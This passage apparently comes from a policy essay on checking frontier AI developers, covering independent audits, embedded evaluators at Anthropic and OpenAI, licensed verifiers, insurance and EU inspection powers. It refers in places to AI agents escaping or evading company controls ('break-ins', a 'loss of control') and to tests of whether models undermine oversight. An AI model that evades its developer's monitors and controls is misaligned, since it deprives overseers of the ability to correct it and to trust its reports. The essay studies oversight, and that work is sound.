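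The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

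Both sides could be partly right. A company needs confidentiality rules, but those rules can still stop evaluators from learning what they need to know. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, whatever OpenAI intended. California's whistleblower rules may not reassure them, since those rules don't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

Outside criticism of OpenAI continued later that month, when METR published weaknesses that two outside researchers had found in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, David Robinson, also resigned and publicly criticised the industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson blamed the companies' culture, but he did not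 accuse OpenAI of publishing anything false in the statement Mowshowitz quotes.

### SB 53's first year

The public can't yet judge the reports developers made under California's SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the state's first yearly account of incidents isn't due until January 2027. The public learned about the break-ins from company posts, a British institute and journalists. Companies may also have reported some of the break-ins to California, although most probably fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

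SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its existing safety policy. Calvin calls it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally, while Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could truthfully report that it had kept every promise in the framework while telling officials very little about how it controls its most capable models.

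## Independent audits, embedded evaluators and government inspection

Step 5 of the argument for monitoring is that regulators need monitoring and independent checks. Few outside checks on frontier developers are fully independent, meaning that the developer neither runs the checking body nor can silence it. The checks differ in who chooses and pays the checker, what the checker may look at and what it may publish. These terms determine whether the checker can uncover something that the developer left out of its reports.

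### What an audit could establish

In many industries, auditors examine a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose the same for frontier AI. Their auditors would have access to the insides of models, the training process, records of how the company makes decisions, and its staff for interviews. They would examine the whole company, since a model can do harm without being sold. They would also compare the company's practices with the law and with good practice in the industry, so a developer could not pass just by keeping the promises in a weak safety framework.

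The proposal has four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditors take on the company's word:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.
- At level 3, they take still less for granted.
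- At level 4, they can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So a company that passed the best audit now available could still, in principle, be deceiving its auditors about something important. That would be harder than filing a false report, since the company would have to mislead experts who can question its staff and compare its records.

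From January 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers. Yearly audits suit things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. Models change much faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Auditors would review the model again after a major release or a serious incident, and software would monitor for smaller changes in between. Without these conditions, an official could be reassured by an audit of a model that the company had since replaced.

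Some of the proposal's writers work for groups that already evaluate AI models, including METR, and those groups could gain work if governments adopted it. Its independence rules are strict, though. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The proposal doesn't settle who should pay auditors, but calls for urgent work on making them less dependent on the companies they audit.

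### Referees whom developers hire

Several American proposals would have governments license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. The government would choose the safety outcomes, and the verifiers would compete to certify developers against them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

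Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them will help a developer defend itself in a lawsuit but won't make it immune. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects that under these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict verifier could then lose clients to a lenient one. Gujarat's pollution auditors, whom the factories chose and paid, show the risk of this arrangement.

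Defenders of private verification, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy analyst Dean Ball, argue that governments are poorly equipped to write the rules because officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and legislated rules soon fall behind the technology. They argue that private verifiers are closer to AI development and that competition gives them a reason to keep their standards current. A government can also withdraw the licence of a verifier that certifies dangerous companies.

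This is a good reply to those who want officials to do all the checking, but it doesn't explain why developers should pick the checkers. When verifiers compete for developers' business, they are rewarded for giving developers what they want. A government could keep the private experts but assign them to companies itself and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Verifiers also need standards to measure developers against, and they might have few under the revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

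LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer still pays the insurer, but an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the resulting harm. It therefore has a reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless companies more.

Insurance works less well for catastrophes, because policies have limits. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, whether the catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $99 billion. A careless insurer could also collect premiums for decades before a catastrophe proved it wrong, so insurance seems better suited to harms that are common enough to price. Insurers may not want the business either. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers'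 requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because criminals or competitors could use some of it. It therefore lets evaluators see the confidential material and report their conclusions.

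Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues.

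Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can make METR remove passages only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. In the lowest tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

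Reviews from the lowest tier are not independent, because Anthropic could stop an unfavourable one from appearing.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to let METR's staff stay. Banks also get bigger teams. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

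By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are harder to apply to Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture, a consulting firm, earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it gains when they have confidence in models like Claude. Its evaluators wouldn't necessarily hide a problem, but they work for a firm that has more to lose from bad news than a nonprofit does. Even a nonprofit that takes no money depends on the company it evaluates for access, and may be tactful to keep it.

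A separate METR review, which began before the embedded programme, shows how much redactions can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the reviewers would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

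Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He may be right, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Still, outside readers had to trust METR that the missing evidence supported those conclusions.

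### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's task concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

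| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
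| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

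The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because regulators know least about those models. OpenAI can stop Transluce from publishing what it finds about them, so the check on those models is not independent. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the agreement doesn't provide for any regulator to receive them.

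*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo researchers work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

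The rules on talking to staff are tighter. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved approach the assessors, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An engineer who doubts a safeguard may therefore be unable to tell Apollo in confidence.

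Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. That restriction is easier to defend because it protects candid discussion among engineers. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is one of the questions a regulator would most want an outsider to answer, since state penalties can depend on it. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

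Both companies grant access voluntarily, so they can also refuse it. OpenAI presents its programme as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Five weeks before it announced METR's access, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

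### What governments can demand

The European Commission can inspect a model without the developer's invitation. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand evaluations of general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine a company simply for refusing to answer a request. Under the AI Act, it can also appoint independent experts, without the developer's input, to evaluate a model and require the developer to give them access, including to source code. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn less from such an inspection than from a METR report, but the officials deciding what to do would see the evidence.

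So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. By late August it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. A company's answer to such a request is still a self-report, although the threat of a fine gives the company a stronger reason to make it complete.

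Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or possibly January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. If the exemption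 covers that period, the Commission's inspectors could arrive too late to see some of the worst risks.

No federal law gives American officials comparable powers. According to Transformer, members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is much closer to bank supervision than Anthropic's arrangement with METR is, because the government would choose the evaluators and the company could not remove them. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, and the government would have to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more.

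Officials can also get information from developers through lawsuits, but only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. That figure is an allegation that has not been tested in court. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do.

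### Who checks the checkers

The hardest objection to step 5 is that every check depends on trusting someone. Suppose an agency doubts a developer's claim that its model has never evaded the company's controls, and sends an auditor. She reads the logs, and an engineer assures her that they are complete. The agency now relies on the auditor, who relies on the engineer. If people can be relied on only after someone has checked them, the agency needs a second auditor to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on without end. A critic of monitoring could conclude that the agency must eventually trust someone and might as well trust the developer.

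That conclusion doesn't follow, because step 4 applies only to parties with a stake in the answer. The series can stop at someone who gains nothing from a false report. Real checkers rarely fit that description perfectly, since a paid auditor wants next year's contract and METR wants to keep its access. But each has much less to gain from a false report than a developer with a model to sell, so an agency is better off relying on them than on the developer.

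The agency can also use several sources. Suppose that each of two auditors misses 30% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But suppose that no existing test can detect 20% of dangerous models, and that each auditor also misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% in total, but together they miss

0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)² ≈ 21%.

A third auditor would only reduce this to about 20%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an agency needs different kinds of evidence more than extra auditors running the same tests. Journalists, victims and whistleblowers know things that no test results contain. Reuters, not an auditor, revealed OpenAI's takeover of the German-language wiki.

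Someone can also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Such a body could repeat only a sample of an auditor's checks. If an auditor reports on 100 claims and has made up 20 of the results, an overseer who repeats five checks at random has a 68% chance of picking at least one of those 20. If the auditor has made up only one, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore good at catching auditors who often make up results, but they could easily miss a single lie about the most important result, so the overseer should always repeat the check behind that result.

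Some evidence is also hard to fake. A company can easily write a false sentence, but three months of false logs would have to agree with each other, with the records of other systems and with what dozens of employees remember. A developer can make later tampering even harder by sending the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if a single character does. When the auditor eventually sees the logs, she can recalculate the code to check whether anyone has altered them, although she still can't discover events that the software never recorded.

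Readers have to take less on trust when evaluators publish their evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright. But she argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, readers need not trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions and can tell which evaluators are competent. Publication also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

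This seems to be the best reply to the objection, because it leaves readers with fairly little to take on trust. An evaluator's honesty is also easier to rely on than a developer's, since an evaluator caught lying has little else to offer. The reply is weaker when companies redact the evidence. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because they could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded it. One remedy, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, is to send regulators the unredacted audit reports.

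Outside evaluators now have to rely on AI systems too. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. For its November report, METR used free access to Anthropic's models mainly to analyse data, so it probably examined the developer partly with the developer's own product. An agent from a different company would be safer, because a check is less reliable when the company being checked supplies the tool.

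### Too few evaluators and too many secrets

Few people can do this work, so it is hard to find several independent sources. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it has reviewed both companies' reports. If its methods miss a danger, that danger could go unnoticed at two of the leading developers. Training more evaluators takes time, and Brundage and colleagues worry that rapid growth could lower quality.

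Better staffing would not make up for weak tests. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers' claims about this are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's measured ability on software tasks depended heavily on METR's own choices, and an honest auditor who chose differently might have reported a different number. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing their own evidence.

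An auditor can still establish many simpler facts that are useful to a regulator, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or whether its monitoring covered a particular model. Checking these would probably have revealed the missed transcripts at Anthropic, though it would not have settled how dangerous its models are.

Outside access also creates security risks, because every evaluator who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public AI models on its account. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

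Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this danger by having evaluators work on company premises with company equipment. This helps keep secrets from leaking, but it also leaves the developer in control of the machines that evaluators use to check it.
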